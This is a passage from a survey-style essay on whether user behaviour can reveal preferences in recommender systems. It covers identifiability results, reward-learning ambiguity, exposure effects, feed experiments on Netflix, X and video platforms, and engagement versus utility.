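A platform could keep one transition matrix for a whole run of responses by showing randomly chosen readers the same kind of slate for a while. These readers would not begin with the settled mix of states that Gassiat and colleagues assume. Alexandrovich and colleagues prove a version of the result for any starting mix, but it uses runs of 11 responses for two states and 36 for three.

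### Lasting taste or passing circumstance

Many recommenders estimate several hidden quantities at once and have to attribute part of the user's behaviour to each. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that split preferences into a stable part and a part that depends on hidden circumstances.

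Suppose a customer's stable taste for pizza is 0.5 and weekends add 0.4, so pizza scores 0.5 on weekdays and 0.9 at weekends. Another model could define her "stable" taste as the sum of the two, then calculate the score by subtracting the weekend effect and adding it back. Every score would be the same, but the quantity labelled stable would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 each Saturday.

Wang and colleagues prove that any invertible mixing of the stable and changing parts leaves all predictions the same if the rest of the model undoes it. Rotating the user and item vectors is a special case. They also prove that the hidden circumstances can be re-expressed on any smoothly distorted scale if the rest of the model is adjusted to match. They call this ambiguity preference entanglement. Because of it, an analyst whose model fits perfectly could report a lasting change of taste when only the customer's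 circumstances had changed.

Two restrictions together remove the ambiguity, but either alone leaves part of it. First, the probabilities of the hidden circumstances must come from a standard family, such as the bell curve, with parameters that depend on information the platform observes about the user. Second, the circumstances must affect preferences through a polynomial whose coefficients depend on the same information. When that information changes, the circumstances and their effects have to change in a coordinated way that a reshuffled model cannot reproduce.

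The proof needs enough variation in what the platform observes. With three hidden circumstances, each described by a bell curve with two parameters, the observed information must take at least seven values that shift the six parameters in independent directions. The analyst must also choose the right family, a polynomial of high enough degree, and the right order in which the parts of a preference influence one another. Different preferences must lead to different item scores, and the records must contain enough information to recover those scores. Even then, the theorem recovers each circumstance-dependent part of a preference without determining its name or scale.

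Wang and colleagues built a recommender with these restrictions and compared it with thirteen others on simulated data and on records from Meituan and Yelp. The conditions changed between training and testing, for example from weekdays to weekends. Their system did best on all twelve ranking measures, by up to 25.6 per cent. Removing either restriction worsened its results on every measure.

This is good evidence that the restrictions help prediction, but weak evidence that the system separated real customers' lasting tastes from their circumstances. Nobody knows the true split for those customers, and a model that mixes the two up can predict just as well. The model also includes what people interacted with but not what they were shown, so a change in what they were shown could be misread as a change in circumstances.

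### Goals and the planning that serves them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an analyst who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what that person wants.

One way to model a person is as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the person's goals. The planner turns those goals into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst observes only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and do what the person does.

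For example, someone watches videos until two o'clock every morning. Her behaviour fits all of these accounts:

- She wants to be asleep by eleven, but gives too much weight to the next video.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly.
- She wants nothing in particular, and watches out of habit.
- She wants to avoid what she does, and always picks the worst action by her own standard.

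Any sensible account has a mirror image in which both her goals and the way she pursues them are reversed. Flipping signs was harmless for the toy reader because the articles flipped too. Here the world stays the same, so a system that served the reversed goals would work directly against her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a machine does, its loss is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence. Watching her in more situations would not help, since the analyst already knows what she would do in all of them.

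Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate these accounts, even though most of them seem absurd. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. "She wants to do exactly what she does" adds almost nothing to that program, so it is one of the simplest accounts. The mirror image of a sensible account is about as short as the original.

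They argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. They support this conjecture with examples, and their formal results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. However, the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that we cannot identify the right goals by simplicity.

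If the analyst asks her what she wants, the theorem applies to her answers too, because answering a question is also behaviour. The analyst can avoid this by assuming that people are mostly sincere and well informed about their own goals. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They are optimistic because people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind. They hope that, given a few minimal assumptions, the analyst could learn the rest from data. They mention a promising early attempt, which starts with a roughly rational planner and then adjusts it to fit systematic mistakes.

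It is less clear how few assumptions would be enough. Assuming that people serve their own goals better than chance would rule out the mirror image and the viewer who always picks the worst action. It would not rule out the possibility that the viewer wants exactly what she does, which is roughly how a recommender that maximises engagement treats everyone. Also assuming that people sometimes make mistakes would rule that out, but would not identify the mistakes. If the viewer's late nights become rarer over a year, the analyst still cannot tell whether she wants them less or controls them better without a further assumption, perhaps about why people come back to a service.

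### What remains unknown when the planner is known

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume that the analyst knows the planner and calculate how much of the reward function remains undetermined. If someone always picks the best option, her choices show which option is best, but not by how much. If she makes logit errors, her choices also show the size of the difference, because she errs more often when the options are close in value. For example, if β is 1 and she picks A over B 88 per cent of the time, the difference in value is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

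The same is true when people compare sequences of events. If they make logit errors, unlimited comparisons between sequences of every length determine the reward for every possible event. The errors add information because the analyst knows their exact form, including β, while error-free comparisons would reveal only how people rank the sequences. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise are not informative in this way.

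Even with logit errors, behaviour alone leaves some ambiguity about the person's preferences. One source is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the person leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for situation s and γ is the weight on the next step, as before, moving from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). These additions cancel over time, so they never change which action is best.

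The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a recommended article is equally likely to be a good read or a waste of time. If a user values a good read at 1 and a waste of time at 0, opening the article is worth 0.5 on average. Reversing the two values also gives 0.5, so her decisions to open articles fit both. Then the platform improves its recommender policy, and 90 per cent of the articles become good reads. Opening an article is now worth 0.9 under the true values and 0.1 under the reversed ones, so a system that had learned the reversed values would rate the new policy as much worse than the old one.

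Skalse and colleagues prove in general that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the old behaviour places essentially no limit on the value that the learned reward function assigns to that action. They call ambiguity unproblematic when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. By that test, behaviour with logit errors is good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment but not in a changed one, such as the one a user faces when a recommender adopts a new policy.

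This result holds only if the reward can vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Data from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. But all these results assume that people's goals stay fixed and that people choose exactly as the model states. Skalse and colleagues accept that people rarely choose that way.

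### When users misperceive their own results

People can also have clear goals and plan sensibly but misjudge how things turned out. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses between options with different success rates and learns these rates from experience. Before each choice, she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. An observer sees her choices but not whether they succeed.

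Suppose the options succeed at rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The user perceives a success with probability 0.9 when the option succeeds and 0.3 when it fails. The success rates she experiences are therefore

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54

Now suppose an unbiased user has options that really do succeed with probabilities 0.78 and 0.54. If both users start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. Each option gives both users the same chance of perceiving a success, so their beliefs change in the same way, and the same argument applies at every later step. Any sequence of choices, however long, therefore has the same probability for both users.

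No method that relies on choices alone can therefore tell the two users apart better than chance. The classifiers that Biechy and colleagues trained on simulated choices were right 50 per cent of the time. An observer who saw the outcomes could tell them apart, but a platform rarely knows whether a recommendation benefited someone.

The bias in this example shrinks the gap between the options from 0.4 to 0.24, but the better option still looks better. A worse bias can reverse the order. If she perceives success 30 per cent of the time after a success and 80 per cent of the time after a failure, the better option appears to succeed at a rate of 0.40 and the worse one at 0.60. She will come to favour the worse option, and her choices will match those of someone for whom it really is better.

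Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene by making an option fail. They prove that this can expose a different bias, confirmation bias, in which a user who strongly expects success tends to perceive failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck with an inferior option forever. She continues to choose her favourite option when it keeps failing, while an unbiased user soon gives up on it. If the biased user is confident enough at the start, the observer can tell the two apart with any desired degree of certainty after a finite run of forced failures.

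In simulations, the two kinds of user differed clearly after 16 rounds when the observer could both dictate users' choices and make them fail, and after 27 rounds when the observer could only make them fail. The second method took longer but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, an average of 9.6 compared with 16.1 under the first.

The test does not work for every bias. Suppose the first user sometimes misses a success but never imagines one, so that the 0.3 becomes 0. She and her unbiased counterpart would then both see every forced failure as a failure, so no schedule of forced failures could distinguish them. With the original 0.3, she would see some forced failures as successes, so the records would eventually differ. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work best in this case. The difference between the records could be small. If the better option always failed,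 it would seem to succeed 30 per cent of the time to the biased user and never to the other, but both would mostly switch to the option that seems to succeed 54 per cent of the time.

Biechy and colleagues also leave open whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias. They did not test the method on people, who may persist after failures out of habit, because their goals have changed, or because they correctly believe that the failures are a fluke. They concede that sixteen forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would allow tests only with consent, low stakes and genuine counter-evidence. Some useful interventions require no deception, such as showing a reader the few hostile articles that distinguished the persuaded reader from the busy one.

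### The assumptions together

Each assumption in this table excludes explanations that would otherwise fit the same record.

| Assumption | What it rules out | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Some items keep the same appeal over time | Rotating all user and item vectors together | The items change, and users appear to have drifted |
| Decisiveness is known | Trading strength of preference against consistency of choice | Someone who chooses more carefully appears to like the item more |
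| The analyst knows which side one article is on | Reversing the sign of every opinion and article | Supporters and opponents swap names |
| Hidden states last for a while and differ in behaviour | Other sets of states that produce the same responses | Distinct states merge, or only an average is recoverable |
| One transition matrix applies, or one for each kind of slate | Other rules of change that fit the same responses | The effect of the slates looks like the user's own change |
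| Observed information affects hidden circumstances, and their effects, in the specified way | Mixing lasting taste with passing circumstances | A temporary change looks like a new taste |
| People pursue their goals with known kinds of error | Absurd or reversed goals | The system serves people's mistakes, or works against them |
| Rewards depend on actions and not on their outcomes | Moving reward between outcomes | The learned values mislead the system when its policy changes |
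| People perceive their results correctly | A biased user who acts like an unbiased user with other options | The worse option looks like the user's informed favourite |

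## Did the user change, or did the recommendations?

A music service shows a listener 100 items a week. In January 20 of them are jazz, and by June 60 are. She always clicks on half of the jazz she sees, so her jazz clicks rise from 10 a week to 30. Her preference hasn't changed, but someone who saw only her clicks would conclude that she had come to like jazz more. Exposure, meaning how much jazz she is shown, is a confounder here because it accounts for the whole increase in clicks.

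Dividing clicks by exposure gives 50 per cent in both months, but this is a fair comparison only if the jazz in June suits her as well as the jazz in January did. Recommenders usually start with the items predicted to suit a listener best, so the extra 40 probably suit her less. If a listener with unchanged tastes would click on half of the first 20 and 35 per cent of the other 40, she would make 24 clicks in total. Thirty clicks would then mean that she likes jazz more than she used to, even though her click rate hasn't changed.

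A rise in the click rate is ambiguous too. Say it goes from 50 per cent to 63:

- The service may have moved jazz to a better place on the page, or become better at picking it.
- She may always have liked big bands, which the service had hardly ever shown her.
- Hearing so much jazz may have given her a taste for it.
- A friend may have taken her to a concert.
- If the figures are averages over many listeners, some of them may have left. When half of the listeners click on 80 per cent of jazz and half on 20 per cent, the average is 50. If three fifths of the less keen half cancel, the average among those who remain is 63.

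Her preferences have shifted only if she has acquired a new taste, whether from the recommendations or from the concert. The big-band case is especially hard to tell from a new taste because either way, the service shows her something, she responds, and more of it follows.

### Habit or lasting difference

Economists face a version of this problem that doesn't involve recommenders, and Zielnicki and colleagues trace it to James Heckman's work in 1981. People who chose something yesterday tend to choose it again today. Either yesterday's choice made today's more likely, which economists call state dependence, or people differ in lasting ways, which they call heterogeneity.

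Suppose users pick either jazz or pop every evening. Those who picked jazz yesterday pick it again today 68 per cent of the time, while those who picked pop yesterday pick jazz 32 per cent of the time. Perhaps all users are alike, and yesterday's choice influences today's. Or perhaps users fall into the two fixed halves that could mislead the model of Sadhukhan and colleagues, with one half picking jazz with probability 0.8 every time and the other with probability 0.2. Four fifths of yesterday's jazz listeners would come from the first half, so this group would also pick jazz today with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

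Longer records can separate these two accounts. If people differ only in their fixed tastes, the sequence jazz, jazz, pop, pop is as common as jazz, pop, jazz, pop, since each contains two of both. If yesterday's choice matters in the way described, the first sequence is about 4.5 times as common. But a taste that drifts independently of earlier choices also produces long runs of the same choice, so ruling out fixed tastes does not show that earlier choices had any effect.

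A better test changes what people choose for a reason unrelated to their tastes. A platform could put jazz at the top of the page for randomly selected users one week, then show everyone the same recommendations the next. If the selected users still pick more jazz than the others, something about the first week changed them, either listening to the jazz or merely seeing it on the page.

### What Netflix can learn from chance

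The Netflix model depends on accidental versions of this test. For viewer i, title j and day t, it uses

Vᵢⱼₜ = Aᵢₜ · Bⱼ + bonuses for the title's place on the page

P(i watches j on day t) = e^(Vᵢⱼₜ) / (1 + Σₖ e^(Vᵢₖₜ))

Aᵢₜ is the viewer's current preference, Bⱼ is the title's position, and the 1 stands for watching nothing. There are separate bonuses for the large banner, the top 25 titles and the top 100. A bonus of 1.1 roughly triples the chance that a viewer watches a title she would otherwise rarely choose. Each title has its own bonuses, which are the same for every viewer.

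Netflix recommends a title to the people it expects to like it, and many of them would have watched it anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compare viewers who look the same to the recommender, and treat the remaining differences in what they were shown as due to chance. Some of them are, because the recommender randomly varies its recommendations. The results would be misleading if the recommender had used information about viewers that the study left out. As a check, the researchers estimated the bonuses again from part of their randomised experiment and got similar values.

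The experiment also provided the 0.86 correlation reported earlier. When some titles become less prominent and lose viewers, some of those viewers switch to other titles and the rest watch nothing. The model predicted the share that would switch to each title and the share that would watch nothing, using data on viewers outside the treatment groups. This is a demanding test of how the model represents substitution.

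The study also breaks down the gap between the chance that a viewer watches a title Netflix has recommended to her and the chance that an average viewer watches it without a recommendation. Of this gap, 51.3 per cent exists because the first viewer was already more likely to watch the title. Another 6.8 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9 per cent comes from recommending titles to people who respond more strongly than average. Crediting the whole gap to recommendations would overstate their effect by about a factor of two.

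In simulations that depend on this separation of exposure from preference, engagement falls by 4 per cent under Netflix's older type of algorithm and by 12 per cent under a list of popular titles. Viewing also becomes more concentrated, with a standard index of concentration rising by 37.5 and 42.5 per cent respectively. Zielnicki and colleagues think the engagement losses are probably underestimates, because viewers would come to trust a worse recommender less, while the model keeps the bonuses fixed.

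The model still cannot distinguish a new taste from a newly revealed one, because it assigns the same preference to any two subscribers with the same history. The distinction hardly matters for predicting tomorrow's viewing, but it matters a great deal for estimating what the same person would have liked after a different year of Netflix recommendations.

### Familiarity, surprise and boredom

If exposure does form tastes, there are several ways it could do so. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* turns three effects from psychology into formulas. Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often. Operant conditioning means that they turn towards things that were better than expected and away from things that were worse. Hedonic adaptation means that their feelings return to a usual level after a while. With u for the user's preference, v for the item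 shown, b for a fixed baseline and γ for the speed of change, the rules are

mere exposure: new u = u + γ(v − u)

operant conditioning: new u = u + γ|s|(sign(s) · v − u)

hedonic adaptation: new u = u + γ(b − u)

The surprise s is arctan(r − r̄), where r is the user's rating of the item and r̄ is an average of her past ratings that gives recent ones more weight. The formula printed in the paper has r̄ − r instead, which would count pleasant surprises as unpleasant, but the paper's explanation matches the version here.

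Suppose a user at u = 0.2 sees an item at v = 1, with γ = 0.1. Mere exposure moves her to 0.28, and hedonic adaptation with a baseline of 0 moves her to 0.18. Under operant conditioning, the change depends on her past ratings. She rates this item u · v = 0.2, so if her past ratings average 0.5, the item disappoints her and she falls to about 0.165, while if they average −0.1, she rises to about 0.223. Her rating differs from the past average by 0.3 in both cases, but the disappointment moves her further, and the paper points out that real users may not react so unevenly.

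The toy reader's opinion already combines two of these effects. Rossi and colleagues' rule, with weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, is the same as adding mere exposure to hedonic adaptation, with γ = 0.01 for each and her starting opinion as the baseline.

The formulas predict different patterns. If a recommender repeatedly shows the same item, under mere exposure the user's preference moves all the way to that item. Under hedonic adaptation it returns to its baseline, whatever is recommended. Under operant conditioning it cycles. The user likes the item more and more until it stops exceeding her expectations, then a slight disappointment starts a decline that ends in boredom. Eventually her expectations fall low enough for something else to surprise her. If the recommender mixes in less certain choices, mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while operant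 conditioning still predicts swings. The swings come faster when users mainly remember their latest experiences.

A platform could test for these differences with experiments. It could show randomly chosen groups different items for a month, which should have no lasting effect under pure hedonic adaptation. To test for operant conditioning, it could show everyone the same item, some after a run of excellent items and others after a run of mediocre ones.

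*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* presents only simulations, and notes that psychologists have not reported the cycles its conditioning model predicts. Its evidence for the other two effects comes from short laboratory studies. In one, each extra viewing of an unfamiliar product's picture raised the product's rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar it was. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Both effects could operate on the same listener, which would make her jazz clicks very hard to interpret without an experiment.

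### Causes outside the platform

Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) represent this with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first directly affects the second. They divide each user's record into periods and assume that her preference is stable within each. Her preference in the previous period and outside circumstances, such as a pregnancy or a major news event, affect her current preference, which then determines what she clicks on or buys.

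The data don't include the user's circumstances, so a neural network estimates them from her behaviour in the period. A second network combines this estimate with her previous preference to predict her new preference and her interactions. The method also learns which parts of a preference affect which categories of item. For example, a pregnant user may start to look at toys while her interest in seafood stays the same. A model that revised her whole preference at once would make her seafood recommendations worse.

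On three real datasets, the method predicted behaviour after such shifts better than the methods it was compared with. But the graph has no arrow from past interactions to current preference. Wang and colleagues left it out because they considered the effect relatively weak and hard to infer from interactions alone, and they report better results without it. The graph also omits what the user saw. If the music service triples its jazz, the first network will infer some "circumstance" to account for the extra jazz clicks, and the model will register a change of taste with an outside cause. The method is a reasonable way to adapt to changing behaviour, but its assumptions rule out the alternative explanations that matter most here.

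Randomisation deals with outside events much more simply. A concert season or an election affects both groups in an experiment, so it cancels out of the comparison.

### Stable averages, changing people

Even a comparison between groups can miss large changes. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, use the same rule for opinions as Rossi and colleagues and ask what happens to a whole population. In their clearest example, the system sends each user one randomly chosen position and repeats it forever. Let α be the weight of the starting opinion and β the weight of the current one. The user's opinion then approaches

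η × starting opinion + (1 − η) × recommended position, where η = α/(1 − β)

If starting opinions and recommended positions both follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3, and the starting opinion has no lasting pull (η = 0), each user ends up with whatever opinion the system happened to send. The distribution of opinions stays the same, but users typically finish about 0.42 from where they began. Successive surveys of different people would show no change, and neither would an experiment that compared the two groups' average opinions or even their full distributions.

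With the toy reader's weights, η is 0.5. The spread of opinions now shrinks to 0.21, so a survey would show a change. It would look like moderation, even though individuals would typically have moved by 0.21, some towards the extremes.

This perfect concealment requires recommendations that have the same distribution as users' opinions but are unrelated to them, which real recommenders are designed to avoid. Lanzetti and colleagues still found large individual changes alongside small population changes in simulations where the system sometimes tried new positions and kept those that users responded to best, provided starting opinions had little influence. Researchers can detect such changes by questioning the same people before and after and checking how well their first answers predict their second.

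### Users who hold back

All these methods assume that a user's clicks follow from what she likes. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) considers people who know that content influences them and sometimes refuse to click for that reason. These users want to enjoy the content and to keep their opinions close to where they started. A user's opinion moves towards an article when she clicks on it and back towards her starting opinion when she doesn't.

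A reader could use the strategy of clicking less and less. Suppose her opinion starts at 0.2 and she receives only articles with p = 1, in batches of eight. Her next opinion gives a weight of 0.5 to her starting opinion, 0.3 to her current one and 0.2 to any article she clicks on. If she always clicked, her opinion would settle at about 0.43. Instead she clicks on all eight articles in the first batch, then four, two, one and none in the following batches, and her opinion returns to 0.2.

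A system that applied the toy click formula to each batch would estimate her opinion at 1, then 0, −0.5, −0.75 and finally −1, although her actual opinion never fell below 0.2. Its estimates would imply that the articles had turned her into a firm opponent, when she had actually stopped clicking because they were persuading her.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh also describe a more flexible strategy, in which the user reduces her clicks only if her opinion has drifted further than she is willing to accept. This lets her keep using the platform while limiting its influence. A fall in clicks is then a sign that the recommendations are changing her opinion, though an analyst would usually read it as a sign that they are failing. The results are theoretical and require users to notice their own drift, which seems doubtful when the change is gradual, although the paper cites large surveys in which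 people say they behave strategically towards recommenders. Even a minority of such users could distort a model that pools everyone's records.

### Experiments on real feeds

Simulations like those of Carroll and colleagues show that recommendations could shift preferences under certain rules. The largest experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether this happens on real platforms.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a video platform in India similar to TikTok. Two million randomly chosen users received random posts instead of personalised ones, while six million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people viewed, mostly attacks on Muslims, by 27 per cent, and the time they spent on the platform by 35 per cent.

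The number of toxic posts that people shared fell by only 20 per cent, because they became 18 per cent more likely to share one when they saw it. An analyst who divided shares by views, as with clicks and exposure in the jazz example, might conclude that the random feed had increased people's taste for toxic posts. Kalra suggests, more plausibly, that when the algorithm stopped supplying what users already liked, they sought it out. Users who had seen few toxic posts before now saw about 13 a month instead of 10, and did not share more of them. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points.

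Users with a strong interest in toxic posts were more likely to leave when their feed became random, which could have biased the results. Kalra therefore calculated how large or small the effects could be under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the range was narrow. The experiment is good evidence that a month without personalisation does little to change people's attitudes, but weaker evidence that personalisation had never shaped them, because tastes formed over several years might survive a month of random videos.

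An experiment on X suggests that it matters whether the user or the recommendations changed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved attitudes on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For instance, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

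Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. An earlier study with Meta, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, found the same when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues show that a feed algorithm can have political influence despite such a result. In their study, the algorithm had led people to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. People kept following these accounts after they left the algorithmic feed, so part of the algorithm's influence on what they saw remained.

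This also makes the lasting effect difficult to interpret. People's attitudes may have stayed the same because their opinions had settled, or because the accounts they followed kept supplying the same arguments. The two groups had also chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for age, education and other characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, however.

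*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a 2022 experiment in which a large Chinese video platform tried to get people to go to bed by promoting short videos of celebrities telling them to sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one promoted video, and most received none. Yet night-time use in this group was 14.75 per cent higher than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later.

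The paper attributes this to discovery, meaning that the campaign corrected the platform's underestimate of how much some people liked celebrity content. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games videos, which appeal to similar users, made up a 3.9 per cent larger share of what the platform recommended to the treatment group and a 4.3 per cent larger share of what they played. Almost all of the change was therefore in what the system showed, since these users were only about 0.4 per cent more likely, relative to other videos, to play a games video when they saw one.

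That favours discovery over a new taste, but it is not conclusive. The shifts in the feed were small compared with the rise in night-time use, so they may not explain all of it. The platform also let the two groups' recommendations keep diverging after it stopped promoting the videos. Giving both groups the same feed afterwards, as Google did with its advertisements, would have isolated any change in the users.

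## Can behaviour separate what people value from what holds their attention?

The bedtime campaign kept people watching, so it succeeded as measured by engagement. But the platform could not tell from its logs whether viewers were glad of the extra time, even if it knew exactly how exposure had affected every click. Most of the methods so far treat a preference as whatever drives a choice, but someone can click all evening and get little utility, which is the benefit to a person by her own considered standard. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

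### Value, span and moreishness

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope that the host will move the bowl out of reach. They model a user as two decision-makers, system 1, which reacts to the item on the screen, and system 2, which thinks ahead. They treat system 2's wishes as the user's real ones, which is a judgement about whose wishes matter, not a finding from data.

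Three numbers describe the content:

- Value, v, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- Span, q, is the chance after each item that system 2 wants another.
- Moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one.

A fourth number, W, is what the user would gain by spending the same time elsewhere. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. The averages per session are therefore

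utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 can foresee all this, and the user stays away altogether if her expected utility is negative.

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so system 2 wants five items on average. The platform then gradually switches to more moreish content.

| Moreishness | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
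| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. But the platform could instead have reached 14 items per session by finding content with a longer span, about 0.93, which would have given the user a utility of 28.

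As long as the user keeps visiting, even the full distribution of session lengths can't separate what she values from what holds her attention. The two phases of a session follow formulas of the same form, so swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. Value does not appear in the formula for length. With v = 3, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.6 gives a utility of 8.5, and content with q = 0.6 and p = 0.8 gives a utility of 1, but sessions average 6.5 items in both cases.

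Moreish content can be good for the user. Suppose moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Utility then peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, but engagement keeps rising until p reaches 0.94, by which point utility has fallen back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until p reaches 0.55.

The problem doesn't always come from system 1, either. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when maximising engagement lowers the user's utility, the most engaging content is either more moreish than the best content, or has a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement is nearly optimal for the user. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds large utility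 losses in a different model, where most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. Its remedy is to start by recommending a mixture of both, which reduces engagement only slightly because a slate has room for several items.

A larger slate is more likely to tempt system 1. If each preview has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, a slate of five tempts it 67 per cent of the time. A larger slate also improves the best option available to system 2, so adding items can help the user at first. But in calculations by Kleinberg and colleagues, the slate size that maximised engagement was usually larger than the one that was best for the user.

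*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes a similar split within each choice. It models a user as choosing items by a weighted combination of the enrichment and temptation they offer. If she weights the two equally, an item with enrichment 0.7 and temptation 0.1 attracts her as much as one with enrichment 0.1 and temptation 0.7.

### Inferring utility from return visits

How long a user stays says little about utility, but when she comes back may say more. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who worked at Meta, start from the idea that a useful visit gives someone a lasting reason to return, while the pull of a merely moreish one soon wears off. They write the rate at which a user visits at time t as

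λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a β₁ e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + b β₂ e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

The sum runs over her earlier visits, and t′ is the time of each. The constant μ is the rate at which she would visit without the influence of earlier visits. Both a and b depend on what she consumed at the earlier visit. The average number of further visits it causes through impulse is a, and the average number it causes through utility is b. Because β₁ is larger than β₂, the impulse term fades faster. This is a Hawkes process, and the effect of each visit fades in the same way as the effect of a friend's post in the model by De and colleagues.

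A factor model produces a and b by giving the user two lists of numbers instead of one, the first for what she finds moreish and the second for what she finds useful. Matching the items in a session against the first list gives a, and against the second gives b. In the simulations, a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5.

Suppose we measure time in days, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A session of clickbait has a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and a useful session has a = 0.1 and b = 0.4. Each directly sets off half a visit on average, so we would need the timing of return visits, not just their number, to distinguish the two.

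| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after clickbait | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited visits by one user would determine the base rate, both decay rates and both of her lists, and that maximum-likelihood estimates converge on the true values. The theorem has several conditions:

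- The two decay rates are positive and different.
- Her sessions vary enough to cover every dimension in which items differ. There is also at least one period during which she would have seen the same items whenever she arrived.
- What a session contains does not depend on when she visited before.
- The analyst knows the items' positions and the formula, linear in the user's two lists, that gives a and b.

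The method relies mainly on the difference in decay rates. After any one session, the extra visits follow a curve that is the sum of two exponentials. If the rates differ, only one combination of a, b, β₁ and β₂ can produce that curve, but if they are equal, the analyst can recover only a + b. Once the analyst has a and b for enough different sessions, finding the user's two lists is much like a regression. The published proof uses one symbol for both the time of a visit and the time since it, but the argument works if the two are kept separate.

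### Feeds that respond to past visits

Personalised feeds usually violate the condition about past visits. Agarwal and colleagues allow the platform to match content to a user's tastes and add some randomness, as long as neither depends on when she visited before. But a recommender may well show different content to someone who opens the app every hour and someone who returns after a fortnight.

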